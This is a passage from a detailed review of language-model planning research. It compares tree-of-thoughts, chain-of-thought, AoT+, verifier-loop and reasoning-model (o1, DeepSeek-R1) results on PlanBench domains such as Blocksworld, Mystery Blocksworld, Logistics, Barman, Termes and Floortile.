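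The direct plans mostly failed because GPT-4 ignored preconditions. In Barman it reused shot glasses without cleaning them, and in Floortile it had a robot paint a tile that wasn't next to it. No method solved any Floortile problem. LLM+P failed there because GPT-4 left out the facts that connect the tiles when it translated the problems, so the robot couldn't move between them. Without an example file, GPT-4 invented facts that the domain file didn't contain, such as `(empty)` for the arm, and LLM+P solved no problems in any domain.

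### How far the time limit decided the result

Tree of thoughts did worse than a single direct prompt, although it used the same model and many more calls. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of calls, which made most searches run out of time. The other reason they give is that GPT-4 ranked partial plans reasonably well but often failed to recognise that a plan had reached the goal, so a search could continue past a correct plan.

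The time limit was severe for this method. If the program keeps five partial plans, as in the Game of 24, and each state has four legal actions, the five-block problem with the twelve-action plan from the start of this report needs about 275 calls. That leaves about 0.7 seconds for each call if they run one after another. A Tyreworld problem with one flat tyre takes nineteen steps and would need about 450 calls, at 0.4 seconds each. GPT-4 probably couldn't list a set of actions that fast in 2023. Running the calls in parallel or using a faster model would change the score without changing the method, so the five solved problems are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 can guide a search.

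The same limit also held back the optimal planner, which solved only 20% of the problems in Barman and 10% in Tyreworld. Liu and colleagues fell back on LAMA in those domains, where it solved 100% and 90%. They did not try an alternative for tree of thoughts, such as a longer run.

*RoT* (2024) gives some idea of how well model-guided search can do on Blocksworld when it isn't cut short. One of the models it tests is phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, grouped by plan length. In the middle column, a problem counts as solved if at least one of ten chains was correct.

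| Actions needed | One chain of thought | Any of ten chains | Search keeping five plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 43.2 | 97.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 61.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.4 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.8 |

The search did far better than ten separate chains at every length, so a model that can hardly plan can still usefully guide a search. The near-perfect score on two-action problems is less impressive because problems with at most five blocks have at most five legal first actions, so a program that keeps five plans need not discard any of them. On longer problems the ratings matter more, and the success rate falls quickly. Two other models did better with the same search but still solved only 32% and 29% of the ten-action problems.

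*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) describes a related method, RAP, in which the language model also predicts the state that follows each action. RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows promising branches to the end and revises its estimates of them according to the outcome. On 602 Blocksworld problems with Meta's Llama 2 70B, the success rate of chain-of-thought prompting fell sharply once a problem needed six or more actions, while RAP's fell much less. In the easier of the two settings, though, the examples in the prompt had the same minimum number of actions as the problem, which revealed a plan length that a planner normally has to find out.

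Hao, Gu and colleagues (2024) compared these methods in a common framework in *LLM Reasoners*. They treat a chain of thought as a search that records the state only as the list of steps so far. They found that search guided by ratings improved accuracy, that keeping more alternatives generally mattered more than looking further ahead, and that predicting each state explicitly helped most in tasks set in a physical environment.

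A longer limit would therefore probably have raised the tree-of-thoughts scores in Blocksworld and Grippers, where GPT-4 could already produce some valid plans. I would expect a smaller gain in Termes and Floortile, because the program depends on the model to list the legal actions, and GPT-4's direct plans in those domains broke the rules about where a robot may place a block or paint a tile. In the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues found that proposing good steps was harder than rating them. The search solved 64% of games when GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 rated them, but only 31% with the roles reversed. Failing to recognise the goal is a smaller problem, since a few lines of code can compare a state with the goal, though the model would then no longer be doing the whole task.

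### Teaching a procedure by example

Stechly and colleagues asked whether chain-of-thought examples teach a model a procedure that it can then apply to other problems. They wrote five prompts, from the most general to the most specific:

- The first adds only the words "let's think step by step" to the problem.
- A state-tracking prompt, which would work for any PDDL domain, gives the state before each action, the reason why the action is legal and the state after it.
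- The table-trick prompt demonstrates the trick of first moving every block to the table, which works for any Blocksworld problem.
- The stacking prompt covers only problems in which all blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower.
- The alphabetical prompt covers only stacking problems whose goal follows the alphabet, such as A, B, C.

They tried each prompt on the kind of problem it was written for, then compared most of them on 261 stacking problems with 3 to 20 blocks. These are about the easiest problems in Blocksworld, because the arm never has to take anything apart and the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order the goal gives. A tower of *n* blocks takes 2(*n* − 1) actions. The table shows the percentage of these problems that each model solved with each prompt, including two prompts that contain solved examples without reasoning.

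| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Blocksworld examples, no reasoning | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| State tracking | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Table trick | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Stacking examples, no reasoning | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking procedure | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

With the stacking prompt, GPT-4 went from 10 solved problems to about 155. The table-trick prompt, which applies to all of Blocksworld, brought GPT-4 to 51.3% and worked better than the stacking prompt for Claude 3 Opus. This contradicts Stechly and colleagues' claim that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near GPT-4's improvement with the stacking prompt. The large gains came from the two prompts that contain a method for solving Blocksworld problems. Telling the models to think step by step had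 almost no effect, and the state-tracking prompt helped GPT-4 only a little and made the other two models worse.

The stacking problems make the table trick look more effective than it is, because all the blocks start on the table and only need to be stacked. Stechly and colleagues found no meaningful improvement on the wider range of problems they wrote it for, which includes towers that must be taken apart first. Their argument that specific prompts matter is stronger on those problems.

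Stechly and colleagues also found that the gains shrank quickly as the towers grew. The examples showed towers of two and three blocks, and no prompt maintained its accuracy much beyond that height. This suggests that the models had not learned the procedure, which is the same for 3 blocks as for 20. They concluded that the models instead match the pattern of the examples.

Alternatively, the model may follow the right procedure but sometimes make mistakes, and longer plans give it more chances to do so. Stechly and colleagues tested this idea with arithmetic. They gave five models all 118 calculations with two one-digit numbers and a one-digit result, and every model got all of them right. Yet GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions made up entirely of such calculations. This rules out errors in the calculations themselves, at least when a model does them one at a time. The model could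 still make errors in copying a long expression or keeping its place in it, and these also grow with length.

In a coin-flipping test, the model is told who flips a coin and who doesn't, and must work out whether the coin ends up heads or tails. Prompted with Wei and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes on problems with up to four people, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until about 30 people. A model can thus follow a procedure well past the length at which Blocksworld accuracy collapses. But the coin problem requires keeping track of only one fact, while stacking requires keeping track of which blocks have been used and which comes next.

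Voting among several answers, known as self-consistency, did not help. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus write five answers to each stacking problem and took the most common plan. With the stacking prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 40.6% to 24.5%, and Claude 3 Opus's went from 24.5% to 26.4%. Most problems produced five different plans, so the vote amounted to a random choice. Voting works when correct answers match and wrong ones differ, as in mathematics problems with a single number as the answer. Each stacking problem has a unique shortest plan, but the models rarely produced it more than once.

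### Many examples instead of reasoning

Bohnet and colleagues instead gave models more examples, each showing a plan without an explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35% of their Blocksworld problems with one example and 48% with 40. Adding more than 40 examples didn't help or slightly lowered accuracy. In Mini-Grid, where a robot collects keys to unlock doors between rooms, the same model reached 77% with 400 examples.

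They also tested how far the benefit extended to larger problems, and their results differ from those of Stechly and colleagues. With one example of three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 25.6% of problems with eight or nine blocks. With 70 examples of three to seven blocks, it solved 36.3%, and with 70 examples of eight or nine blocks, it solved 18.4%. So small examples can improve performance on larger problems, though a model that had learned a general method would be expected to solve more than 36.3%. The step from seven blocks to eight or nine is also much smaller than the step from 3 to 20.

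Bohnet and colleagues also tested tree of thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search, but only on trip planning and meeting scheduling, not in a classical domain. These tasks have no sequence of actions with preconditions, and each problem has a single correct answer or a fixed set of constraints to meet. Search made a weak model more useful on these tasks. With one example, an older Gemini model using tree of thoughts solved 29% of the scheduling problems, compared with 19% for GPT-4 Turbo without it. With ten examples, the Gemini model solved 31% and GPT-4 Turbo solved 71%. A method in which copies of a model debate the answer did about as well as Monte Carlo tree search.

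### A search inside one answer

Tree of thoughts uses a program to keep track of the search. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) instead prompts the model with examples of a full search, including failed attempts and backtracking, so that the model writes out a whole search in one answer. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, found that models following such examples lost track of the state and proposed actions that fit a different arrangement from the one they had reached.

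Their improved version, AoT+, makes two changes. First, the examples restate the full current state at regular intervals and give it a label such as "1.2.1", which marks the first option tried after the second option after the first opening move. The model can then go back to a labelled state without working it out again. Second, Sel and colleagues build the examples by combining pieces of four failed attempts at random and ending with the final steps of a successful one, which is easier than having a person write a sensible search.

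They compared AoT+ with chain-of-thought prompting and with a verifier loop, which sends a validator's error reports back to the model for another try. AoT+ uses a validator only for the final check. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Domain | Chain of thought | Verifier loop | Algorithm of thoughts | AoT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld | 35 | 82 | 45 | 82 |
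| GPT-4 | Logistics | 14 | 70 | 24 | 80 |
| Claude | Blocksworld | 43 | 19 | 66 | 82 |
| Claude | Logistics | 27 | 26 | 41 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Blocksworld | 25 | 34 | 35 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Logistics | 5 | 30 | 32 | 75 |

GPT-4's 82% on Blocksworld is close to the human participants' 78% in the Arizona study. This is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary language models can't plan by themselves, because GPT-4 was an ordinary 2023 model and received no corrections.

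Sel and colleagues then tested each change separately. Random examples alone left GPT-4 at 44% on Blocksworld, about the same as with the older method. Restating the state alone raised it to 84%, so nearly all of the gain came from having the model write down the current state. This seems to conflict with the failure of Stechly and colleagues' state-tracking prompt, which restated the state around every action. However, AoT+ also shows failed attempts and how to return from them. The problems also differed in size: Sel and colleagues followed PlanBench's set-up, which has at most five blocks, while Stechly and colleagues' stacking problems have up to 20. No experiment here varies one of these factors while holding the other fixed.

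Some of the comparisons are less solid than the main result. GPT-4's chain-of-thought answers on Blocksworld averaged 67 tokens, hardly more than the plan itself, and their 35% matches GPT-4's score when it gives only a plan. AoT+ answers averaged 313 tokens. With Claude, the verifier loop did worse than a single attempt, which is odd for a method that only adds corrections. Sel and colleagues suggest that its prompts suit GPT-4 best. GPT-4 reached only 39% with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own plan, but two solved examples in that prompt contain errors that could have misled it. One begins by unstacking a block that is on the table, and the other labels a valid plan as invalid.

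AoT+ used about 2,070 tokens per Blocksworld problem, prompt included, while the verifier loop used about 6,450 because it resends the conversation with each correction. Accuracy with the AoT+ prompt rose sharply with model size, from 5% of Blocksworld problems for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 52% for the 70-billion version and 77% for the 405-billion version. Sel and colleagues did not try larger Blocksworld problems or renamed domains, so their results don't show whether GPT-4 would have kept its 82% there. When they published, OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote out long reasoning without examples in the prompt, had been available for four months.

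## September 2024: the first reasoning model on PlanBench

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. Within a week, Kambhampati's group had run both on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld instances and on the renamed versions. The group then added Logistics, the puzzle game Sokoban and a verifier loop. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

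### Small instances

The group gave the new models the same English prompts as the ordinary ones, without a solved example. Because o1-preview did not always follow the required format, GPT-4o mini converted its plans to PDDL before the group checked them. The table shows the percentage of instances that each model solved. The DeepSeek-R1 scores come from the leaderboard in *LLMs and Planning*, the group's public code repository.

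| Test | Instances | o1-preview | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 600 | 97.8 | 56.6 | 99.1 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 600 | 52.8 | 19.1 | 43.3 |
| Blocksworld with random strings | 600 | 37.3 | 3.5 | 25.8 |
| Long Blocksworld | 110 | 23.6 | 0.9 | 53.6 |

On plain Blocksworld, o1-preview solved 587 instances, while the best ordinary model had solved 376. On Mystery Blocksworld, where models can't rely on familiar words, the gain was proportionally much larger, from 26 instances to 317. o1-mini did no better than Llama 3.1 405B on the plain version, but it solved 115 Mystery instances, while Llama solved 5 with the same kind of prompt.

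The Mystery vocabulary was already public and might have been in o1-preview's training data. To check this, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced it with newly generated random strings, which o1-preview cannot have memorised. The success rate fell to 37.3%, still far above GPT-4's zero. o1-preview may have identified the four actions as Blocksworld's from their preconditions and effects and translated them back, but doing that would itself require using the stated rules.

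In one problem, object b craves object c, and the goal is for c to crave b. In its printed answer, o1-preview listed the preconditions of each of its four actions and noted what satisfied each one, for example that an earlier step had restored "harmony". Ordinary models tended to skip this bookkeeping. The printed explanation is only a summary, since OpenAI hides the reasoning that comes before it.

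Adding a solved example to the prompt lowered the Mystery score from 317 to 247. The group had seen a similar drop with most ordinary models on plain Blocksworld.

o1-preview showed the same pattern in Logistics, solving 94% of the instances in the original wording and 52% after the group renamed everything. GPT-4 had solved 14% in the original wording. With the names replaced, o1-preview lost a little under half of its successes in both domains, whereas ordinary models had lost nearly all of theirs in Blocksworld.

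### Longer plans and Sokoban

For a harder test, the group generated 110 instances with 6 to 20 blocks whose shortest plans take 20 to 40 actions. o1-preview solved 26 of them (23.6%), mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 actions, and o1-mini solved one.

In one problem that o1-preview got wrong, six blocks stand in a single tower, in the order a, c, e, f, b, d from bottom to top, and the goal is a tower in the order e, f, a, c, b, d. o1-preview returned 22 actions. It put d on the table, picked up b and tried to stack it on c. This fourth action was illegal because e was still on c, so the plan failed. If o1-preview had put b on the table too and left d there until the end, the remaining actions would have formed a valid plan of 20 actions, which is the minimum.

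o1-preview's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 23.6% on the larger problems, so its error rate per action must have risen sharply. If it had kept making independent mistakes at the same rate as on plans of about eight actions, it would still have solved about 92% of problems that need 30. Larger problems have more blocks to track and need more reasoning before each choice, and o1-preview may have stopped reasoning too early.

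The 110 long instances were also in PDDL, while the 600 small ones were in English, and GPT-4 had done much worse in PDDL. The format probably explains little of the drop, though. In *Bridging the Reasoning Gap*, Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025) gave o1-preview PDDL descriptions of 50 problems with five or six blocks and shortest plans of 16 to 18 actions. It solved 88% of them on the first attempt, so it could read PDDL well enough.

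In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes around a walled grid until they stand on marked squares. The worker cannot pull a box, so one pushed into a corner is stuck there. Sokoban is harder than Blocksworld in that a bad move can make the problem unsolvable, rather than just adding two or three actions. o1-preview solved 7 of the group's 55 Sokoban instances (12.7%).

### Problems with no solution

A planner should also be able to report that no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues give the example of an analyst who wants to certify that no sequence of steps lets an attacker into a computer network. Ordinary models almost never recognised an unsolvable problem and returned a useless plan instead. OpenAI had presented o1 as better at recognising such problems.

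The group took 100 of the small Blocksworld instances and added one fact to each goal that made it unreachable. In one of them, the goal requires block d to be on c and c to be on d. The prompts were in PDDL, so that o1-preview could not reinterpret a loosely worded goal. It responded in three ways:

| o1-preview's response to an unsolvable instance | Plain Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
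| States that no plan exists | 27% | 16% |
| Returns an empty plan without explanation | 19% | 5% |
| Returns a full plan, necessarily wrong | 54% | 79% |

Any consistent arrangement of blocks can be reached from any other, so a Blocksworld goal is unsolvable only if it contradicts itself. A model can detect this by checking the goal facts against each other, without any search, so a score of 27% is poor.

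o1-preview generated justifications for some of its wrong answers. One was that a goal fact had been true at some point during the plan, though it was false at the end. Another was that a was on c because a was on b and b was on c, but in PDDL `(on a c)` means that a is directly on top of c.

o1-preview also made the opposite mistake. It declared 11.5% of the solvable instances with random strings impossible, although it never did this in plain Blocksworld. That is 69 of 600 instances. Against these stand 16 correct verdicts on the 100 unsolvable ones, so across the two sets about four in five of its verdicts of "impossible" were wrong. In plain Blocksworld all 27 were right. The verdict was therefore trustworthy in the familiar wording, though rare, and close to worthless in the disguised one.

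### Costs and times

An ordinary model's answers cost about the same from one question to the next. OpenAI charged for o1's hidden reasoning at the same rate as for its visible answer, and users could not limit the length of the reasoning. The group spent $1,897.55 on the o1 models in less than a week.

| | Cost per 100 instances | Seconds per instance, Blocksworld | Seconds per instance, Mystery |
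|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | $42.12 | 40.4 | 83.4 |
| o1-mini | $3.69 | 10.8 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4 | $1.80 | not given | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.44 | not given | not given |
| Fast Downward | almost nothing | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With random strings, o1-preview took 111 seconds per instance. Fast Downward solved every instance on a personal computer. It needs the problem in PDDL, while o1-preview worked from English, but an ordinary model can often translate the English into PDDL for a few cents, as in LLM+P.

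In the journal version, Valmeekam and colleagues go further and call accuracy alone a misleading measure. They report a case study in which other ways of using more computation at answer time did as well as o1 for the same money. This is plausible for plain Blocksworld, given the prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 54.8% of the instances in one attempt. If its attempts were independent, five would include a valid plan for about 98% of the instances, at about $2.20 per 100 instances, and a validator could pick out the valid one.

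The same calculation does not apply to Mystery Blocksworld. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved no Mystery instances without an example, so retrying would not help. Error reports had also barely helped GPT-4 there. o1-preview cost more, but it could solve renamed instances that the cheaper models could not.

### The verifier loop

The group had earlier combined ordinary models with a validator, under the name LLM-Modulo. With a reasoning model in the same role it becomes LRM-Modulo. The loop runs as follows:

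1. A program sends the model the domain and the instance.
2. The model reasons and returns a complete plan.
3. The validator checks the plan. If the plan is valid, the program returns it and stops.
4. Otherwise the program sends the model a new prompt that reports the error. For the six-block tower above, it would report that the fourth action fails because c is not clear.
5. The model returns a new plan, and the program goes back to step 3, until a plan passes or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

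The loop raised o1-preview's success rate on the 110 long Blocksworld instances from 23.6% (26 solved) to 98.2% (108 solved), and on the 55 Sokoban instances from 12.7% (7 solved) to 43.6% (24 solved). It raised o1-mini's success rate on the long Blocksworld instances from 0.9% to 10%.

The validator guarantees that every plan the loop outputs is valid under the PDDL rules, whatever generated it. The system is therefore sound, but it is not complete because the loop may run out of rounds before finding a valid plan. The loop also can't catch a model's false claim that no plan exists, since VAL has no plan to check.

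The 98.2% thus measures the model and the validator together. The loop's success still depends on the model, because a validator can only reject plans. If a typical state allows four actions, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 actions, so random guessing would almost never find a valid plan. The score shows that o1-preview usually produced a valid plan within a modest number of attempts.

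The score doesn't show whether o1-preview used the error reports. It may have repaired its plans, or started again each time until it succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 23.6% chance of success, fifteen attempts would reach 98.2% without any feedback. Real problems differ in difficulty, so the hardest ones would need more attempts. In Sokoban, the gain is what one would expect from only four or five independent attempts. The model probably failed some Sokoban instances every time, whatever the validator reported.

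Borro and colleagues ran the comparison that separates the two explanations, though on smaller problems and mainly with o1-mini. Their error messages showed whether the whole plan could be executed, which action failed first and what the state was just before the failure. Four rounds of these messages raised o1-mini's success rate on 50 problems from 30% to 68%. When they instead resent the original prompt for every unsolved problem, without error messages, the success rate rose to 62%.

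The six-point difference is three problems out of 50, which could easily be due to chance. When o1-mini also had a written strategy, it reached 90% after four rounds with error messages and 89% without, so most of the benefit came from trying again. With error messages, o1-preview went from 88% to 98% after one round and to 100% after two, so it eventually solved every test problem of this size.

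The loop is still useful. A program can check a plan with little compute, so a model that succeeds one time in four is good enough if someone is willing to run the repeated attempts. But a success rate after corrections is not comparable to a first-attempt score. The leaderboard in *LLMs and Planning* puts the two side by side, listing o1-mini's 10% on the long instances, which is the score with the loop, next to o1-preview's first-attempt score of 23.65%.

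### How much the reasoning budget explains

Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 a "quantum improvement" on PlanBench but concluded that its gains were not general or robust, citing its results on long and unsolvable instances and the drop after renaming. They added that a system without guarantees should not make plans where a mistake is dangerous.

Their paper also contains the best objection to this reading. They noticed that o1-preview's use of reasoning tokens levelled off on harder problems, and that on plain Blocksworld it did not follow the number of states a search program would have had to examine. They suspected that OpenAI had limited the early version, which could have lowered both its cost and its scores. At the price Borro and colleagues list, $60 per million output tokens, the average cost of 42 cents per instance pays for about 7,000 tokens, including the answer. If such a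 limit caused the failures, they are weak evidence of what reasoning models can do in general.

Borro and colleagues found that o1-mini used about as many reasoning tokens on the problems it failed as on those it solved. If the model had been failing because it ran into a fixed limit, it should have used more tokens on the problems it failed.

The same study shows that o1-mini often lacked a good method. Borro and colleagues wrote a short strategy for Blocksworld based on the table trick. With this strategy in its prompt, o1-mini solved 49 of the 50 problems on the first attempt, compared with 15 without it, and used over 4,000 fewer reasoning tokens per problem. Strategies written by o1-preview helped less, and o1-mini solved an average of 46% of the problems with them.

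o1-mini could reliably use the table trick on six-block problems but usually did not find it on its own. Stechly and colleagues had seen no meaningful gain from teaching ordinary models the same trick on general Blocksworld problems, though some of their problems were larger. A model with a good method needs fewer tokens, so it is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it failed because of a poor method or a tight token budget.

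A fairer test of the objection would be a later model with more room to reason. OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, but the PlanBench leaderboard has no entry for it. The nearest thing to one is an experiment by Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *PEA*, on other parts of PlanBench. They list their model as o1, without a version number. (Papers from this period sometimes mean o1-preview by this, as Borro and colleagues do, so the identification is likely but not certain.)

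Wang, Weng and colleagues used 500 Blocksworld instances that require an optimal plan and 285 Logistics instances that require only a valid one. Each prompt contained one solved example. The table shows the percentage of instances solved with a direct question and with an added chain-of-thought instruction.

| Model | Cheapest plan in Blocksworld, direct | With chain of thought | Logistics, direct | With chain of thought |
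|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.8 | 23.0 | 9.8 | 15.4 |
| o1-mini | 36.4 | 37.0 | 22.8 | 21.1 |
| o1 | 64.8 | 90.4 | 57.2 | 71.9 |

The instruction to reason helped o1 a lot, although OpenAI advised users to keep prompts for these models simple. In Blocksworld, the gain did not come from spending more time, since o1 took 99 seconds per instance with the instruction and 135 without. In Logistics, it took 182 seconds with the instruction and 97 without. The instruction may have led to the Blocksworld result by making o1 look for a lower-cost plan instead of stopping at the first valid one.

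The Logistics scores are lower than o1-preview's 94%, which is surprising for a newer model. But *PEA* used different instances, with plans of up to about forty actions, and longer plans may explain the lower scores.

Wang, Weng and colleagues also had each model write a Python program that searches for a plan, then ran the program on every instance. The programs by o1 and o1-mini solved all 500 Blocksworld and all 285 Logistics instances. o1's program took 2.6 seconds per Blocksworld instance, including a share of the time o1 spent writing it. GPT-4o's program also solved all of the Blocksworld instances, but only 78 of the Logistics ones. For small problems, writing a search program was thus easier for these models than searching for plans themselves, which supports the group's point about cost.

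DeepSeek-R1 gives better evidence on the objection, because the group ran it on the same instances as o1-preview. It solved slightly more of the plain Blocksworld instances and more than twice as many of the long ones, 53.6% against 23.6%. However, the group stores the results for the long instances with its verifier-loop runs, and o1-mini's figure there is a loop score, so R1's may be one too. If it is a first-attempt score, a model only four months newer than o1-preview overcame much of the apparent limit on long plans. On the renamed instances, R1 did worse than o1-preview.

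Other tests of R1 also found high scores on small Blocksworld problems. In *Cost-Awareness in Tree-Search LLM Planning* (2025), its success rate was between 84% and 100% for every plan length from 2 to 12 actions. The rate was lowest for six-action plans, so length did not matter much in this range.

*Inspire or Predict?* (2025) reports much lower numbers for R1, which solved 35 of 50 problems in Blocksworld, 13 of 42 in Logistics, 4 of 22 in Depot (which combines transport with stacking crates), and 0 of 30 in a domain called Mystery. The last score and the 43.3% on the leaderboard most likely come from different domains. The set sizes match old competition problems, and the 1998 competition had a 30-problem domain called Mystery. That was the transport domain that McDermott disguised, and its rules have nothing to do with stacking blocks.

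The group was therefore right that o1-preview was far better than any ordinary model but still unreliable on longer, renamed or unsolvable problems. R1's result on long plans gives some support to the budget objection as an explanation for that unreliability, though no budget could guarantee correct answers. The drop after renaming lasted longer than the difficulty with 20-action plans, but it was not permanent either. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without a planner or a loop, averages about 97% on four PlanBench sets that include Mystery Blocksworld and renamed Logistics.

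## September 2024: o1 on Barman, Tyreworld, Termes, Floortile, Grippers and Blocksworld

The PlanBench results cover little besides Blocksworld and Logistics, two old domains with simple rules. In the same month, Wang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4 on six domains, four of which have much more complicated rules. They found that o1-preview solved every problem in Blocksworld and Tyreworld, 90% in Grippers, and none in Barman, Floortile or Termes.

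The study appeared as a workshop paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. It uses far fewer problems than PlanBench, probably ten per domain, since o1-preview's success rates are all multiples of 10%. Its basic prompts come from LLM+P, the 2023 experiment with GPT-4, and describe both the rules and the problem in English. The project's public repository has one answer per model for each problem, so no model had a second try.

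### Three questions and four kinds of error

Wang and colleagues evaluate models on three criteria. Feasibility is whether a plan can be carried out and reaches the goal. Optimality is whether it does so without unnecessary actions. Generalizability is whether the model still succeeds in settings it is unlikely to have seen in training, which they tested by replacing the words of a domain with random symbols.

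They also sort the errors into four types:

- The plan breaks a rule, as when GPT-4 put b2 on a block that already had another block on it.
- The model doesn't produce a workable plan. It may get stuck partway, for example, or say that the problem has no solution.
- The model misreads the goal, for example by building a tower upside down.
- The plan is wasteful, with more actions than the problem needs.

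A valid plan can use more actions than necessary. In Grippers, a robot with two grippers can take two balls to the next room in five actions: pick, pick, move, drop, drop. If it carries them one at a time, it needs seven.

The other error types overlap, since a model that misreads the goal may also break a rule on the way to the wrong arrangement. VAL can distinguish an illegal action from an unmet goal, but a person has to judge whether the model misread the goal. The repository listed an automatic evaluation script as still to come, so people probably did much of the sorting by hand.

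### The scores beside tree of thoughts

The table compares o1-preview's scores with two sets of GPT-4 scores that Liu and colleagues reported in 2023, one with a single solved example in the prompt and another with tree of thoughts. Scores are the percentage of problems for which the model produced a valid plan. The last column gives the range of true success rates compatible with o1-preview's score, assuming ten problems per domain.

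| Domain | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, tree of thoughts | o1-preview | Plausible range for o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 30 | 5 | 100 | 69–100 |
| Tyreworld | 15 | 0 | 100 | 69–100 |
| Grippers | 50 | 20 | 90 | 55–100 |
| Barman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–31 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–31 |
| Termes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–31 |

In the top three domains, o1-preview's lead over tree of thoughts is too large to attribute to chance. The smallest gap is in Grippers, where o1-preview apparently solved 9 of 10 problems and tree of thoughts solved 4 of 20. If both had the same true success rate, o1-preview would lead by this much less than once in a thousand times. In the bottom three domains all the scores are zero, so the methods can't be ranked there.

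The comparison is rough, mainly because the 200-second limit cut off most of the tree-of-thoughts searches, while o1-preview could finish its reasoning. The models are also a year apart in development, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from reasoning training and how much from a better underlying model.

The problem sets differ too. Liu and colleagues used 20 problems per domain, and Wang and colleagues apparently used 10. If those 10 were the easier half, o1-preview had an advantage. Liu and colleagues had also published their problems in 2023, so some may have been in o1-preview's training data.

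The 100% score in Blocksworld is consistent with the much larger PlanBench test, where o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 instances. A model with that success rate would solve all ten problems about 80% of the time.

### Where o1-preview succeeded

The Tyreworld result was the most surprising, because the plans are long and GPT-4 had solved almost none of the problems. Replacing one wheel takes 19 actions. The agent opens the boot, takes out the jack, pump, wrench and new wheel, and inflates the wheel. It loosens the nuts, jacks up the car, undoes the nuts, swaps the wheels, does up the nuts, lowers the car and tightens the nuts. It puts away the old wheel and the three tools and closes the boot. Each further wheel adds 11 actions, so replacing three wheels takes 41.

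The usual mistake in Tyreworld is to jack up the car before loosening the nuts. This also goes against common sense, since the wheel would turn with the wrench. A model that has learned how people change tyres therefore already has most of the plan and only has to repeat it for each wheel.

Blocksworld and Grippers also have simple strategies. In Blocksworld, a planner can put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks. In Grippers, a robot can deliver the balls one at a time, because no delivery interferes with the next. The usual mistakes in both domains come from losing track of the current state, such as using a gripper that is already full, and o1-preview mostly avoided them.

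However, Wang and colleagues found redundant actions in many of o1-preview's valid plans, so the model did better on feasibility than on optimality.

### Barman

Barman problems can also be solved with a simple procedure, but o1-preview solved none of them. Its typical error was to fill a glass without a free hand. The robot also needs a free hand to clean a glass and to shake the shaker. A person mixing drinks would hold the glass in one hand and the shaker in the other, but in Barman this makes the next step illegal because neither hand is free.

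If the glasses and the shaker start out clean, one cocktail takes ten actions:

1. Pick up glass A.
2. Fill it with the first ingredient.
3. Pour it into the shaker, which stands on the table.
4. Clean glass A.
5. Fill it with the second ingredient.
6. Pour it into the shaker.
7. Put down glass A.
8. Pick up the shaker.
9. Shake it.
10. Pour the cocktail into glass B.

Steps 4 and 7 are the easiest to miss. Without step 4, the robot would fill a dirty glass, which was GPT-4's usual mistake in 2023. Without step 7, it would shake the shaker while holding a glass in its other hand.

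For the next cocktail, the robot also has to empty and clean the shaker, put it down, and pick up and clean glass A, so the recipe takes fourteen actions. The documentation of *pddl generators* shows that the smallest Barman problems in the 2011 competition's optimal track required three cocktails from three ingredients, with four glasses. Making all three by this recipe takes 38 actions, and using the wrong hand for any of them makes the plan invalid.

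None of this is hard for a classical planner such as LAMA, which had solved every Barman problem in the 2023 experiment.

### Termes

In Termes, models most often break the rule that the robot can place a block only at its own level. To add a second block to a square, the robot therefore has to stand on a block in a neighboring square. To add a third, it has to stand on a stack of two, and it needs a single block next to that stack to climb up.

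A tower of three blocks thus takes at least six blocks, arranged as a staircase of heights one, two and three. If the goal is the tower alone, the robot must then remove the other three. In general, a tower of height *h* takes *h*(*h* + 1)/2 blocks, and *h*(*h* − 1)/2 of them are temporary.

The goal includes none of these temporary blocks, so a model that plans by looking at what the goal still lacks will not place them. It will send the robot to the right square and have it place three blocks from the ground, but the second placement is illegal. Tyreworld has no comparable difficulty, since every step can be inferred from the goal and the usual way of changing a tyre.

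### Floortile: a solvable problem declared impossible

Wang and colleagues include a Floortile problem for which o1-preview gave no plan and answered that the goal was impossible. The problem has a solution, and anyone who knows the right test can confirm this without searching for a plan.

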